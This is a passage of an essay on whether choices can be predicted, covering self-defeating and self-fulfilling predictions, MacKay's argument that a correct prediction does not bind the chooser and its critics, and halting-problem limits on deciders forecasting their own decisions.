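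Few real people are like Fred. Rummens and Cuypers suggest that people defy a prediction under some conditions and accept it under others. For example, someone may defy a prediction after learning that the predictor is trying to manipulate her, or that the prediction relies on a social influence she would rather resist. Her response function then depends on more than the prediction. If a friend tells her that she will vote for the Greens, the prediction may be a fixed point, but the same prediction from a campaign consultant may lead her to vote for another party. Rummens and Cuypers call this ability to accept or defy a prediction "take-it-or-leave-it control" and conjecture that it is an important part of free will, even in a deterministic world.

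### Whether determinism contradicts itself

Takács draws a stronger conclusion from the contrary chooser. In the example, a superintelligent predictor must press a red or a blue button at 11:59 to predict which color bulb will light at noon. A sensor called the Negator detects which button it has pressed and lights the other bulb.

Suppose the predictor is right about every event. Then $P_n = E_n$ for each event $E_n$ and its prediction $P_n$. But the Negator ensures that $P_n \neq E_n$ for one event. Takács concludes that "scientific" determinism, which she equates with determinism itself, is contradictory.

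The contradiction follows from assuming together that the predictor reveals its prediction before noon, that the Negator works, and that the prediction is correct. We can give up the last assumption and still hold that the past and the laws of nature fix everything that happens. An external predictor would correctly forecast the whole episode, including the original predictor pressing the blue button at 11:59 and the red bulb lighting at noon.

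Takács prefers an argument by the philosopher Victor Gijsbers that is meant to block this reply. Gijsbers argues that an external predictor has to calculate its forecast from the same laws and starting state, so it will fail if it uses the same method as the predictor inside the world. But it can instead follow the episode step by step, from the internal predictor's calculations to the button, the sensor and the bulb, until the episode ends at noon.

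Rummens and Cuypers argue that Ada could not work out the external forecast for herself and then defy it. The forecast is by definition what she will actually do, so to defy it she would have to do something she does not do.

### Announcing a chance

Oscar may have more success if he announces a probability. Suppose Ada uses a random number to choose her button, and the chance that she presses red depends on the chance $p$ that Oscar announces:

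$$g(p) = 0.9 - 0.8p.$$

(This $g$ is unrelated to the laws of nature above.) If Oscar announces that she is certain to press green, so that $p = 0$, the chance of red is 0.9. If he announces that she is certain to press red, the chance of red is 0.1. She tends to go against what she hears, but Oscar can still make a true announcement. Setting $p = 0.9 - 0.8p$ gives $1.8p = 0.9$, so $p = 0.5$. His announcement is therefore true if he says the chance of red is one half.

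If $g$ is continuous, meaning it has no sudden jumps, at least one announcement is true. When Oscar announces 0, the actual chance can't be lower than he announced, and when he announces 1, it can't be higher. The two must therefore be equal for some announcement from 0 to 1. Grunberg and Modigliani (1954), in *The Predictability of Social Events*, and Herbert Simon, in a paper of the same year, used Brouwer's fixed-point theorem, a more general result of this kind, to show that correct public predictions about society are possible in principle.

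People had doubted this because a forecaster who corrects a prediction for its effects changes those effects, and then has to correct it again. If Oscar starts with 0.9, the actual chance would be 0.18. Announcing 0.18 would make it 0.756, and so on. Grunberg and Modigliani, in *Reflexive Prediction*, complain that the philosopher Roger Buck misunderstood their theorem by starting from this endless series of corrections. In this example the series approaches 0.5. If the response were $g(p) = 1 - p$ instead, the series would alternate between 0.9 and 0.1 forever, yet an announcement of 0.5 would still be true. The forecaster can solve $g(p) = p$ directly, without making successive corrections.

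Scriven claims that a contrary chooser can falsify announced percentages as easily as single predictions. If someone predicts that she will choose from one half of her options $r$ per cent of the time, she can do so $100 - r$ per cent of the time. But this rule makes an announcement of 50 per cent true. To falsify every announcement, the percentage she actually produces would have to jump at some point as the announced percentage rises. For example, she could always press red if the announced percentage for red was 50 or less, and never press it if the percentage was higher.

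Scriven points out that such jumps may well occur in elections. Suppose 1,000 people are voting and 520 of them support a candidate, but 40 of them will vote against her if a poll predicts that she will win, because they only want her to do respectably. If the pollster announces more than 50 per cent, she gets 48, and if he announces 50 or less, she gets 52, so no announced percentage is correct. Even without such voters, the fixed point may be a result that can't occur, because votes come in whole numbers. Three voters, for example, can't give anyone exactly half the vote.

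Economies can have the same problem. Jordan (1980), in *On the predictability of economic events*, continued Grunberg and Modigliani's research with a model of an economy in which people trade under uncertainty. He found that there may be no statistically correct public prediction, even in otherwise well-behaved economies, unless the forecaster uses only a very narrow class of data.

Ada would also learn very little about her decision from a true announcement of 0.5, because she would know that the two buttons were equally likely but not which one she was going to choose. If she is a deterministic program with no random numbers, $p$ could instead be the share of days on which she presses red over many years, but she still could not tell from that share what she will do today.

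### When Ada makes the prediction herself

Now suppose Ada makes the prediction and nobody else is involved. Let $G$ stand for "Ada will decide on green", $B_A G$ for "Ada believes, while still undecided, that $G$", and $K_A G$ for "Ada knows, while still undecided, that $G$". If she is contrary towards her own predictions, believing that she will decide on green leads her to decide on red, so

$$B_A G \rightarrow \neg G.$$

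If she knew that she would decide on green, she would believe it and therefore decide on red. But nobody can know something false, so she can't know that she will decide on green. For the same reason, she can't know that she will decide on red.

This proves that one kind of chooser can't have foreknowledge of her decision, but only under certain conditions. Her belief must reach whatever makes the choice early enough to change the result, and she must be contrary towards *her own* predictions. Being contrary towards Oscar's predictions makes it easier for her to predict herself. If she knows that she always does the opposite of what he announces, then when she hears him say "red", she can infer that she will choose green before she has decided.

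If Ada decides on green whatever she predicts, her response function doesn't stop her from knowing this beforehand. If she instead decides on whichever color she predicts, either prediction would come true, so she can't use that as a reason to predict one rather than the other. Ismael thinks decisions are like this. A machine asked "What answer are you about to display?" will be correct whatever it displays. Similarly, a person who asks herself what she will decide can't get the answer wrong, because she settles it by answering. On this view, the self-fulfilling prediction *is* her decision, so it can't give her knowledge of that decision in advance. But she might still have evidence about what she will decide from another source, such as Ruth's therapist.

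Ismael also argues that people can't have settled beliefs about their future until they have made their choices. Even if someone could simulate her own decision, she could use the result to do the opposite. Almost everyone can defy a prediction in this way, but a response function describes what a person *would* do after hearing one, and she might not defy it. Rummens and Cuypers give the example of someone who hears a prediction that he will help his neighbour fix a shed tomorrow. He could refuse just to prove it wrong, but he sees no good reason to, so he helps. If he knows this about himself, his ability to refuse doesn't prevent him from knowing that he will decide to help.

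## MacKay's argument that a correct prediction does not bind the chooser

Donald MacKay (1922–1987), a Scottish physicist who became a brain researcher, argued that nothing obliges people to believe a prediction of their own choice, even a correct one. Suppose a man could refuse to help his neighbour but is sure to help. He seems to have good reason to believe a prediction that he will, but on MacKay's view he would make no mistake by rejecting it, even though observers would be right to accept it and wrong to reject it. MacKay thought this left room for free choice even if physical causes fix everything that happens in the brain.

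The idea came from a puzzle about looking at one's own brain. The Ratio Club, a small group of scientists that included Alan Turing, began meeting at the National Hospital in London in the late 1940s. *A Critical Analysis of Donald M. MacKay's Contribution to Theology and Science* (Coghill, 2023) quotes MacKay's memory of one of its sessions, in about 1952. MacKay had imagined a person who can inspect any part of her own brain while it is working. She has to use her visual system to look at it, and using it changes it. Other people could therefore see some states of her visual system that she never could.

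MacKay didn't think this was a deep problem, because someone could describe those states to her. But she would then have to believe the description, and believing it would change whatever part of her brain holds her beliefs, which he called the cognitive mechanism. He often compared the result to the howl of a microphone placed in front of its own loudspeaker.

### From a brain state to a choice

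MacKay published the argument in 1960 as *On the Logical Indeterminacy of a Free Choice*. He assumed that the brain is deterministic only to see what would follow. Applied to Ada and Oscar, the argument goes:

1. Ada's brain is deterministic, and what she believes is part of its state. Her beliefs can't change unless her brain does.
2. At eleven, Oscar observes her brain without disturbing it and writes a complete, correct description of its state. Ada hasn't seen the description, so it describes a brain whose owner doesn't believe it.
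3. If Ada came to believe the description, her brain would change, and the description would no longer fit.
4. So Ada would be wrong to accept the description, although Oscar is right to accept it.
5. Oscar calculates from the description that Ada will press red. His calculation starts from a state she would not be in if she believed him, so his prediction doesn't bind her.

This doesn't apply to every fact about Ada's brain. In *Man as a Mechanism*, a talk that gives a short version of the argument, MacKay (1960) grants that she could believe a description of the part that controls her metabolism without making it false. Reading about her breathing might make her breathe faster, but Oscar could allow for this and give her a description that is accurate once she has read it. MacKay thought this adjustment was impossible only for the part of the brain that has to take in the description.

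To decide whether a prediction binds someone, MacKay used a test that Coghill quotes from his exchange with the philosopher William Hasker: "Would a MacKay-believing-this be correct? Would a MacKay-disbelieving-this be incorrect?" If both answers are yes, the prediction has an unconditional claim to his assent. Write $b(P)$ for what Ada would do if she believed prediction $P$, and $d(P)$ for what she would do if she disbelieved it. Then

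$$P \text{ has a claim to Ada's assent} \iff b(P) = P \text{ and } d(P) = P.$$

The term "unconditional assent" is misleading. In *Scientific Beliefs about Oneself*, MacKay (1970) explains that he means assent that a person's theory and data logically commit her to, whether she likes it or not. For example, anyone who accepts the astronomy used to predict the next eclipse has to accept the predicted date, although the astronomy could be wrong.

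MacKay used this idea to define a free choice. A decision is free if nobody will make it unless the agent does, if she is in a position to make it, and if there is no complete specification of the outcome that, if she knew it, she would be correct to accept as inevitable and unable to falsify. In *MacKay vs. Cramer* (1986), he insists that the issue is whether such a specification exists, even if nobody ever shows it to her. When a critic asked whether she could choose to believe it, MacKay answered that the question doesn't arise, because she never sees it in the case he is discussing.

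### Ada's beliefs and Ada's act

MacKay concludes that Ada is not obliged to accept any complete description of her present beliefs or any prediction of her choice, but he does not separate these two conclusions.

We can prove the conclusion about her beliefs without any neuroscience. A complete description of what Ada believes must include whether she believes the description itself. If it describes her as not believing it, she would make it false by believing it. If it describes her as believing it, she would make it false by disbelieving it, so disbelieving it would not be a mistake. Either way, the description fails MacKay's test.

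This proof is better than the reason MacKay first gave. In *Need Human Choice Imply Physical Indeterminateness?*, he says, crediting the basic point to Popper, that a predictor who tried to allow for the effects of his prediction would have to allow for the effects of allowing for them, and so on without end. But the series doesn't have to be endless, because a program can hold a complete description of itself. The proof also allows for a brain state, imagined by the philosopher John Thorp, that nobody could be in without knowing it. Ada might correctly believe a description of that state, but the description would have been false if she had disbelieved it.

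The conclusion about her choice doesn't follow. Let $B$ be the state of Ada's brain at eleven and $R$ the statement that she presses red. Oscar knows that $B \rightarrow R$. If Ada hears his prediction, she is no longer in state $B$. Together, $B \rightarrow R$ and $\neg B$ imply nothing about $R$. She may still press red, as Peter might still press green after reading his computer's prediction. Oscar has lost his original grounds for predicting red, but he can look for others by working out what Ada would do if she believed "red" and what she would do if she disbelieved it. If she would press red in both cases, his prediction binds her.

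Suppose a machine has caught her brother's sleeve, and the red button will stop it. Ada will press red if she expects to press red. She will also press red if, for some odd reason, she expects to press green. So she is right to believe "red" and would be wrong to disbelieve it. The four kinds of chooser come out as follows, if we now take the response functions to give what Ada does after forming a belief, and treat disbelieving "red" as expecting green:

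| Kind of chooser | If she believes "red" | If she disbelieves "red" | Does "red" have a claim? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always red | Presses red and is right | Presses red and is wrong | Yes |
| Always green | Presses green and is wrong | Presses green and is right | No |
| Conform | Presses red and is right | Presses green and is right | No |
| Contrary | Presses green and is wrong | Presses red and is wrong | No |

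MacKay's conclusion that a correct prediction does not bind the chooser is false of people who would press the same button whatever they believed. The prediction "green" binds someone who always presses green, for example. The conclusion is true of a conformer, because she is right whichever button she expects to press, and of a contrary chooser, because she is wrong whichever she expects.

Binding predictions are rarer than predictions that stay correct when the chooser is told them. With three options, only three of the 27 response functions give the same act whatever the chooser believes.

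MacKay's example is a choice between porridge and prunes. He says nobody could offer you an infallible prediction of your choice, because the prediction would only be an invitation to make up your mind. On this basis he sorts what people do into three classes. The first is involuntary actions, such as a sneeze that has gone too far to stop, which an observer could predict to the person concerned. The second is voluntary actions, which may have physical causes, but no prediction of them stays valid when someone offers it to the agent. The third is spontaneous events, which have no sufficient physical cause.

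But if you can't stand prunes, you will choose porridge whether or not you have heard the prediction. Coghill gives an example from his own hotel breakfasts. If someone told him that he would have the full English without beans, he would believe it, because he would never have beans. He chooses his breakfast voluntarily, yet an observer could tell him part of that choice in advance.

MacKay came close to admitting this. Coghill quotes a passage in which MacKay allows that a description may bind a person almost as much as it binds an observer if it is vague enough, or about a time far enough in the future, or about parts of the brain that believing it wouldn't affect. "She will press red" is an extremely vague description of Ada's brain, because countless brain states lead to her pressing red.

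MacKay also made an exception, but it doesn't cover Ada's rescue. Christopher Tinker, who defended him in a theological journal in 2004, reports that MacKay considered an outcome up to the agent unless its sufficient causes are independent of her cognitive mechanism. A sneeze fits this exception. Ada, however, presses red because she sees the danger, knows what the button does and wants to save her brother, and MacKay counts knowledge and priorities as parts of the cognitive mechanism. The only part of that mechanism her act is independent of is her belief about which button she will press. MacKay must either call the rescue unfree or accept that a prediction can bind someone who chooses freely.

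The same issue arises in the Bible when Jesus tells Peter that Peter will deny knowing him, and a few hours later Peter does. Coghill put this case to MacKay after a lecture, and MacKay compared the prediction to a parent telling a child that she will win a race in order to encourage her. Coghill suggests that Peter had forgotten the prediction by the time he denied knowing Jesus. Peter disbelieved the prediction and was wrong, so it passes half of MacKay's test. If he would have given way to fear even after believing it, it passes the other half too, and the denial was still his own act.

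### Whether something can be true for only one person

MacKay sometimes called his view logical relativity, by analogy with Einstein's theory, because he thought Oscar's description was true for Oscar but not for Ada. C. J. F. Williams objected in 1960 that whatever is true for anybody is true for everybody. He compared the description with "Ada is mistaken in thinking that it is Tuesday." Oscar can believe this sentence, and it may be true, but Ada can't believe it without contradicting herself. If the sentence is true, it is an ordinary truth that Ada cannot know, so there is no need for a kind of truth that varies from person to person.

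MacKay partly accepted the analogy, but replied that telling Ada about her mistake can correct it, since she can change her mind about the day and agree that she *was* mistaken. Telling her the state of her brain can't resolve the matter in the same way, he argued, because no complete description of her present state is available for her to accept. He also changed his terms, proposing to call the description "valid" for isolated observers and "logically indeterminate" for the chooser until after the event, and to keep "true" for statements that are true for everybody.

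The difference between the two cases is smaller than this reply suggests. Ada can also agree at noon that Oscar's description *was* correct at eleven, as MacKay himself held. And at eleven her brain is in the state Oscar describes, even though she can't believe his description without changing that state. Coghill adds that "valid" is a confusing choice, because logicians use it for statements that are true always and everywhere.

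J. W. N. Watkins, a philosopher sympathetic to Popper, agreed with MacKay that a free choice is undetermined but disliked the relativity in MacKay's account. In 1971 he proposed an amendment that would make Oscar's prediction true for everyone. Fink explains in *Indeterminacy of a Free Choice* that the amendment adds an "other things being equal" clause. Oscar might then predict, "If nobody tells Ada about this, she will press red."

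Ada can believe this conditional statement without making it false. But if Oscar tells her, she knows that the condition has failed, so she can't infer that she will press red. Oscar can infer this as long as he says nothing. The statement is equally true for both of them, and they differ only in what they can conclude from it. This preserves the difference MacKay noticed between observer and chooser without making truth relative.

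MacKay rejected the amendment, but Coghill finds an important concession in his reply. MacKay says that the chooser has no reason to deny that distant observers have correctly predicted both her choice and what she will believe when she makes it. He adds that she would be deluding herself if she thought she could falsify their secret predictions.

Fink concludes that the chooser is ignorant of something the observers know. MacKay denied this. According to Tinker, MacKay told Hasker that what the predictor knows wouldn't be knowledge for the chooser if she had it. This is true of a contrary chooser, whose belief in the prediction would make it false, but not of Ada when she is about to save her brother, since she could believe Oscar's prediction and still be right.

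### Predictions that allow for Ada's belief

Oscar could also announce an adjusted prediction, which he works out by assuming that Ada will believe it. MacKay accepted that she might be right to believe such a prediction, but said she wouldn't be wrong to disbelieve it, because it is true only if she believes it. According to Tinker, MacKay concluded that adjusted predictions, unlike unadjusted ones, can't bind even the observers, since their truth depends on what Ada believes.

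This is the right answer for a conformer. It doesn't work for someone who would press red in any case, because Oscar's adjusted and unadjusted predictions of her act would be the same, and both would bind her. The claim about observers is also too strong, because an observer who has worked out that Ada will believe the prediction has no reason to doubt it. MacKay also granted to Hasker that onlookers might be able to predict her assent.

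Fink thinks that Oscar should be able to find adjusted predictions by solving equations that include the effects of his announcement, although he calls this a fallible intuition. Fixed points exist for many choices, which supports Fink's view, but not for a contrary one. Thorp imagined a computer that feeds someone adjusted predictions, and claimed that in three of his four cases the person would be right to believe them. Tinker objects that Thorp has shown only that the person *may* believe the prediction, while MacKay asked whether she *must*.

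To develop the objection further, Hasker borrowed the story of Osmo, a young man who finds an old book that correctly describes his life so far and then describes his death in a plane crash. Osmo tries to prevent what the book describes, but it all happens anyway. Hasker argued that an agent is free only if no such book exists, even one the agent doesn't know about. MacKay agreed, and said that no such book could exist for free choices.

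Hasker then pointed out that if everything in Ada's world has sufficient causes, so do Oscar's announcement and her reaction to it. Suppose those causes lead her to believe him. It is *logically* possible for her to disbelieve him, but given the state of her brain she can't, so it isn't in her power to falsify the prediction. Hasker thought a person who couldn't help falsifying every prediction she heard would be no freer.

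MacKay replied that Hasker had confused what Ada is psychologically able to do with what she is rationally obliged to do. She may be unable to reject the prediction, but she would not be mistaken if she did, because the prediction would then be false.

This reply is hard to combine with what MacKay wrote elsewhere. In the article about porridge and prunes, he admits that a choice would be in doubt if you had no power to falsify a prediction of it. He argues that you do have this power, and that an observer who keeps quiet only denies you the opportunity to use it. His definition of a free choice also mentions being unable to falsify a specification. If that power matters, Hasker has described someone who lacks it. Coghill regards this kind of case as a strong counterexample to MacKay's original argument.

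Feucht (1999), in *Determinism and the Semidecidability of a Free Choice*, similarly complains that MacKay takes for granted an agent who is free to believe a prediction or not. He repeats the argument with predictions about whether the agent will believe them. "Ada will believe this prediction" is true if she believes it. Feucht thinks "Ada will not believe this prediction" has an indeterminate truth value. But if she doesn't believe it, it is true, and Ada is the only person who can't be right in believing it, because her belief would make it false.

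### Whether the result is a tautology

Hasker's last objection was that nobody could fail MacKay's test of freedom. By that test, Ada is unfree only if some prediction of her action would be correct whether or not she believed it. Hasker thought MacKay's assumptions ruled this out for any prediction she knew about, and so made it a tautology that there is no such prediction. Hasker concluded that the test must be wrong, because only tautologies follow from a tautology, and "Ada is a free and responsible agent" isn't one.

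Tinker replies that Hasker doesn't explain why the result is a tautology, and that it might be a necessary truth of some other kind. This doesn't help MacKay much, because if it is a necessary truth that every agent with a brain is free, his test can't distinguish free agents from unfree ones. Coghill says that MacKay never meant anything further to follow from the tautology, because the tautology was the result MacKay wanted.

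Hasker is right to call it a tautology that no complete description of belief has a claim on Ada, since this follows from what "complete" and "claim" mean. It is as true when she is about to sneeze as when she is choosing her breakfast, so we can't use it to tell which of her acts are free. But he is wrong to call it a tautology that no prediction of a choice binds the chooser, because this is false when Ada is about to save her brother.

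### The charge of a modal fallacy

Coghill's own objection is about the word "inevitable". MacKay held that Ada's choice may be inevitable for Oscar but not for her. Coghill takes "inevitable" to mean necessary, or true in every possible world, where a possible world is a way things could have been. With $\Box$ for "it is necessary that", there are two claims to keep apart:

$$\Box(B \rightarrow R) \qquad\qquad B \rightarrow \Box R$$

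The formula on the left means that Ada presses red in every world in which her brain is in state $B$. The formula on the right means that if her brain is in state $B$ in one world, she presses red in every world, including worlds that have no red button. Determinism supports only the formula on the left. Inferring the formula on the right from it is called the modal fallacy, and Coghill thinks MacKay commits it when he treats the outcome as inevitable for Oscar. On Coghill's account, everyone, including Ada, has to accept $\Box(B \rightarrow R)$, but nobody has to accept $\Box R$.

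He also objects that almost nothing has an *unconditional* claim to assent. He once told an audience in Birmingham that the sun would set at 5:41, and they accepted this until he said he meant sunset in Livingston.

But MacKay had explained that he meant the assent that a person's theory and data commit her to. Oscar knows that Ada's brain is in state $B$, and he knows the laws that lead from $B$ to red. He therefore has to accept that she will press red, even though there are possible worlds in which she doesn't. If this is all that MacKay means by "inevitable for Oscar", he doesn't commit the fallacy.

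Coghill repairs the argument by comparing two worlds. In one, Oscar keeps the description to himself, Ada's brain is in state $B$, and she presses red. In the other he tells her, so her brain is not in state $B$. Coghill points out that $\Box(B \rightarrow R)$ then implies neither $R$ nor $\neg R$. He infers that she may or may not press red,

$$\Diamond R \wedge \Diamond \neg R,$$

and concludes that Ada's future is open in that world.

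The repair has the same gap as MacKay's step from Ada's beliefs to her choice. When Oscar tells her, her brain enters a different state, $B'$. Coghill says that physical determinism still holds in all the relevant worlds. If so, $B'$ and her surroundings fix what she does next, just as $B$ did. The outcome seems open only because Coghill is still using a premise about $B$. There are possible worlds in which she presses green whether or not Oscar tells her.

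The repair would also make sneezing count as a free action. Suppose state $B$ leads to a sneeze, and Oscar tells Ada this when it is too late for her to stop it. Once she hears this, her brain is no longer in state $B$, so by Coghill's reasoning it is open whether she will sneeze.

### Observers, choosers and freedom

Oscar's prediction binds him only if he is isolated from Ada, as well as being someone other than her. Coghill describes how MacKay extended the argument to two people in conversation who can each inspect the other's brain. Like the machines in Popper's society, they form one system. Neither can have a complete and binding description of that system, though a silent third person could.

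*Free will in a mechanistic universe?* (Landsberg and Evans, 1970) reaches a related conclusion about all predictors inside a deterministic universe. It uses a self-defeating prediction like the one Ismael's machine enters into the box.

Suppose Ada can read her mother's face and always does the opposite of what her mother expects. Her mother is then not bound to accept any prediction of Ada's choice, because she will be wrong whatever she believes. But when Ada is about to save her brother, and would do so whatever she believed about her choice, she is in the same position as any outsider. So the asymmetry MacKay found is real, but it is between people whose beliefs about the act would affect it and people whose beliefs would not. The chooser is often the only person in the first group, but sometimes other people are in it too, and sometimes she is not in it.

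Whether a prediction binds someone does not determine whether she acts freely. A person under hypnosis might be unable to do anything except the opposite of what she expects. No prediction would bind her, yet few people would call her free. Ada's rescue of her brother is a free act on most accounts, even though a prediction does bind her. MacKay has other conditions for freedom, including that the agent must be in a position to make the decision. He could use them to exclude the hypnotised person, but then those conditions, rather than the lack of a binding prediction, would distinguish free acts from unfree ones.

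MacKay also has a better argument that determinism and responsibility are compatible. In the breakfast article, he says that a choice is rational only if it is closely connected to the state of the brain that weighed the pros and cons. A physical gap between the two wouldn't make the choice more responsible, and might make it less so. This argument doesn't depend on whether anyone could tell the chooser what she will do.

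Fink also rejects the idea that being unpredictable makes someone free, but he thinks a chooser decides freely only if she does not know the result while she is deliberating. If she already knew, he says, we would look for the decision in the past. He allows an exception for a person who learns what she will decide, stops deliberating while she has this in mind, and starts again later when she is thinking of something else. He admits that such a person would seem a little schizophrenic. Ruth trusts her therapist's prediction but does not yet see why she should adopt. Her case is a problem for the view that she must put the prediction out of her mind before she deliberates.

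MacKay's test is also stricter than knowledge requires. Suppose Ada is a conformer, and Oscar has worked out that she will believe him if he says "red". He says it, she believes him because he has an excellent record, and at ten to twelve she decides on red. If she had disbelieved him, she would have chosen green and her disbelief would have been correct, so she was not bound to accept his prediction. But her belief was true, she got it from a reliable source, and she held it before she decided. The fact that she was not bound to accept the prediction is therefore no reason to deny that she knew what she would decide.

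## How much computing it takes to know a decision early

Ada can learn her decision from Oscar because he has already calculated it. If nobody tells her, she has to work it out herself, and the theory of computation limits how early she can do so. Suppose again that she is a deterministic program that takes a description of a problem as input, compares red with green, and prints her choice. Could she, or any other program, find out what she will print before she prints it?

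### A program that does the opposite

Suppose a programmer claims to have written a perfect predictor, $P$. It takes the code of any program, together with an input for that program. It always stops and answers "red" or "green", and it is right whenever the program makes a choice. The following steps show that $P$ cannot exist:

1. Use $P$ to write another program, $C$, whose input is the code $x$ of some program.
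2. $C$ runs $P$ to find out what that program would choose if its input were its own code.
3. $C$ then chooses the other button.
4. Now run $C$ on its own code, $c$. It uses $P$ to find out what $C$ chooses on input $c$, which is the choice it is about to make.
5. If $P$ answers "red", $C$ chooses green, and if $P$ answers "green", $C$ chooses red. Either way $P$ is wrong.

In symbols, $C(x)$ is always the opposite of $P(x,x)$, so $C(c)$ is the opposite of $P(c,c)$. But if $P$ were perfect, $P(c,c)$ would equal $C(c)$.

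Mathematicians call this a diagonal argument. It can be pictured with a table that has a row for every program and a column for every input, where each entry is the program's choice on that input. $C$ does the opposite of what $P$ gives for the diagonal entries, where a program's input is its own code. In the 1930s, Alan Turing used an argument of this kind to show that no program can solve the halting problem, which is to tell, for every program, whether it will ever stop.

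The proof depends on $P$ always giving an answer. A program that runs $x$ and reports its choice is never wrong, but if we build $C$ from this program, running $C$ on its own code never ends, so $C$ makes no decision to foresee. Mandayam Nayakar and Srikanth (2012) give the proof in *Uncomputability and free will* and conclude that the predictor must loop in this case.

They also conclude that free choice needs an "extra-physical" mind, because no algorithm can predict every agent. This doesn't follow. The contrary chooser $C$, which calculates the prediction instead of hearing it, consists of $P$ plus a few lines of ordinary code. If $P$ wrongly predicts "red", anyone can run $C$ and see it choose green. Another predictor could get $C$ right, although we could then build a different program to defeat that predictor.

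### Deciders with a deadline

Lloyd (2013), in *A Turing test for free will*, applies the diagonal argument to anything that makes decisions, which he calls a "decider". He assumes that deciders obey the laws of physics and that a computer, which may be quantum or use random guesses, could in principle simulate those laws. He considers only yes-or-no decisions, and he doesn't claim that anyone could simulate a human being in practice.

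Let $d(k)$ be the answer that decider $d$ gives to problem $k$. By the halting problem, no program can tell for every $d$ and $k$ whether the decider will reach an answer and, if so, which one. But this allows the decider as long as it likes. Lloyd notes that real deciders have deadlines. A dog that hasn't decided to flee by a certain point will have to fight. He therefore counts silence at the deadline as a "no":

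$$d_T(k) = \begin{cases} d(k) & \text{if } d \text{ answers within } T \text{ steps} \\ \text{no} & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

The deadline $T$ can be longer for longer programs and problems. A program can now always find the answer by running $d$ until the deadline, so the question is whether any program can find it faster.

Lloyd uses a method that Juris Hartmanis and Richard Stearns published in 1965. Suppose a predictor $f$ always works out $d_T(k)$ within $T$ steps. Define a new decider $g$ that, given $k$, answers the opposite of $f(k,k)$. If $g$ also finishes within $T$ steps, $f$ must predict it correctly, so when $g$ is given its own code, it must answer both $f(g,g)$ and the opposite, which is impossible. Lloyd concludes that any general method must sometimes take more than $T$ steps.

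His proof leaves out the small amount of computing $g$ needs to copy its input and reverse the answer, in addition to running $f$. Suppose the deadline is a million steps and the predictor always needs 900,000. If copying and reversing take 10,000 steps, $g$ finishes after 910,000, and the contradiction follows. But if the predictor needs 999,000 steps, $g$ misses the deadline, so its decision counts as "no" and the predictor may be right. Strictly, the argument shows that no general method can always finish with more than a small margin to spare.

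### Running oneself in advance

The simplest way for Ada to predict herself is to run a copy of herself and see what it chooses. In Python, she might look like this:

```python
def choose(problem):
    forecast = choose(problem)
    return compare(problem)
```

The second line runs a copy of the whole program, which begins by running another copy, and so on. No copy ever reaches the third line, where the comparison takes place. If the whole program finished in $t$ steps, the copy would also take $t$ steps. But the program has to run the copy and then do at least one more step, so $t \geq t + 1$, which is impossible. On a real computer, the program would crash when it ran out of memory.

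This happens even though Ada isn't contrary. She doesn't use the forecast, and the comparison would give the same result without it. The recursion theorem guarantees that she can have her own code, but not that she can finish running it inside a single run of that code.

Ada could give each copy a limit on how many further copies to run. The last copy would make the comparison without forecasting first. If Ada ignores her forecasts, every copy will choose what she chooses, and her forecast will be right. If she always does the opposite of her forecast, it will be wrong however many copies she allows.

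She could also simulate only `compare`, the part of her that makes the choice. This simulation ends, but Lloyd argues that it is less efficient for a decider to simulate itself than to just decide.

Lloyd's limit is on how long a prediction takes, so a slow prediction can still finish before the decision if it starts early enough. Suppose the comparison takes Ada one minute and simulating it takes ten. If she starts the simulation at 11:00, she has the result at 11:10, forty minutes before she makes the comparison. At 11:00 she must already have the data she will use at 11:50, but she doesn't need a faster way to compute the result.

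### Why deciders feel free

Lloyd thinks these results explain why people feel that their decisions are open. A decider can't in general know its decision without going through a process at least as demanding as making it. The decision therefore feels undetermined, even if physics has determined it. He thinks this would still be true if a neuroscientist monitoring the decider's brain predicted the decision first.

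Lloyd proposes a test in which deciders ask themselves whether they make decisions, whether they do so by reasoning that a computer could simulate, whether they can simulate their own behaviour and that of others, and whether they can predict their own decisions. A decider that answers yes to the first three and no to the last is likely to believe that it has free will. A thermostat fails because it is too simple to model itself. A phone's operating system could pass, since it allocates memory to itself and has to run its algorithms to determine the result. Lloyd adds that passing the test doesn't require consciousness.

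He also says that anyone who answers yes to all four questions is lying. This is right if the last question means "Can I predict *all* my decisions?", but not if it means "Can I predict *any* of them?"

### From every decider to this one

Lloyd recognises this difference in places. He says that some decisions, but not all, must be unpredictable, and that nobody can always tell beforehand which are predictable. But elsewhere he writes, "You can't short cut the decision making process", and claims that predicting a decision takes at least as much effort as making it *on average*. His theorem shows only that every general method is slow for at least one decider, which doesn't support a claim about the average, because a method can be slow for one decider and fast for a million others.

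Lloyd's own lunches are a counterexample. For years he and his wife ate at the same restaurant in Santa Fe, where he studied the menu for a long time and felt that he might choose anything on it. He always ordered the half plate of chile rellenos, and his wife always knew he would. She could predict this from his past orders without simulating his brain, and nothing in the theorem prevented Lloyd from doing the same.

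Some of Lloyd's results about self-questioning also cover less than they seem to. He imagines a decider that can either answer a problem itself or simulate any other decider on request. He proves that no program can compute, for *every* such decider, what it answers when it simulates itself. But a decider that says "yes" to every problem it answers itself will correctly report "yes" when asked to simulate itself on one of those problems. It still can't tell, for every program it might have to simulate, whether the simulation will ever finish. So it can't answer some questions about its own future, but those questions need not be about its own choices.

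In fact, no single decision can be uncomputable. Ada will choose either red or green today, so one of these two programs gives the right answer:

```python
print("red")
print("green")
```

One of them is right, though we may not know which. "Uncomputable" describes an infinite family of questions when no single program can answer all of them correctly. To *know* her decision, Ada needs good grounds for one answer, and a program that happens to print the right word doesn't give her any. But a halting-problem proof doesn't show that she lacks such grounds in a particular case.

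Azadi (2025), in *Computational Irreducibility as the Foundation of Agency*, makes this mistake. One of its theorems relies on a set of starting states for which it is undecidable whether a system will ever reach some condition. But each starting state raises only one yes-or-no question, which a one-line program can answer by printing the correct word, so the set is empty. The paper also defines a process as irreducible if, for almost every input, the shortest program that produces its output from that input is about as long as the process's running time. But the process's own code produces that output, and its length is fixed, so no process whose running time keeps growing with larger inputs can meet the definition. Those are the processes the definition is meant to describe. The sound part of the paper applies the familiar halting problem to agents that can run any program.

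Ganguly (2025), in *Dual Computational Horizons*, claims that a reasoning system can't in general calculate how far ahead it can predict a chaotic environment. He relies on the halting problem but doesn't show how to turn it into a prediction problem, so the proof is only a sketch. Even a complete proof would apply to forecasting an environment, not to an agent predicting its own decision.

### A million steps or a hundred

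Now suppose that Ada's code gives each button points in 500,000 rounds and chooses the button with the higher total:

```python
red = green = 0
for i in range(1, 500_001):
    red += 7 + i**2 % 7
    green += i**3 % 7
choice = "red" if red > green else "green"
```

In round $i$, green gets the remainder when $i^3$ is divided by 7. Red gets 7 points plus the remainder when $i^2$ is divided by 7. If each addition to a total counts as one step, the comparison takes a million steps.

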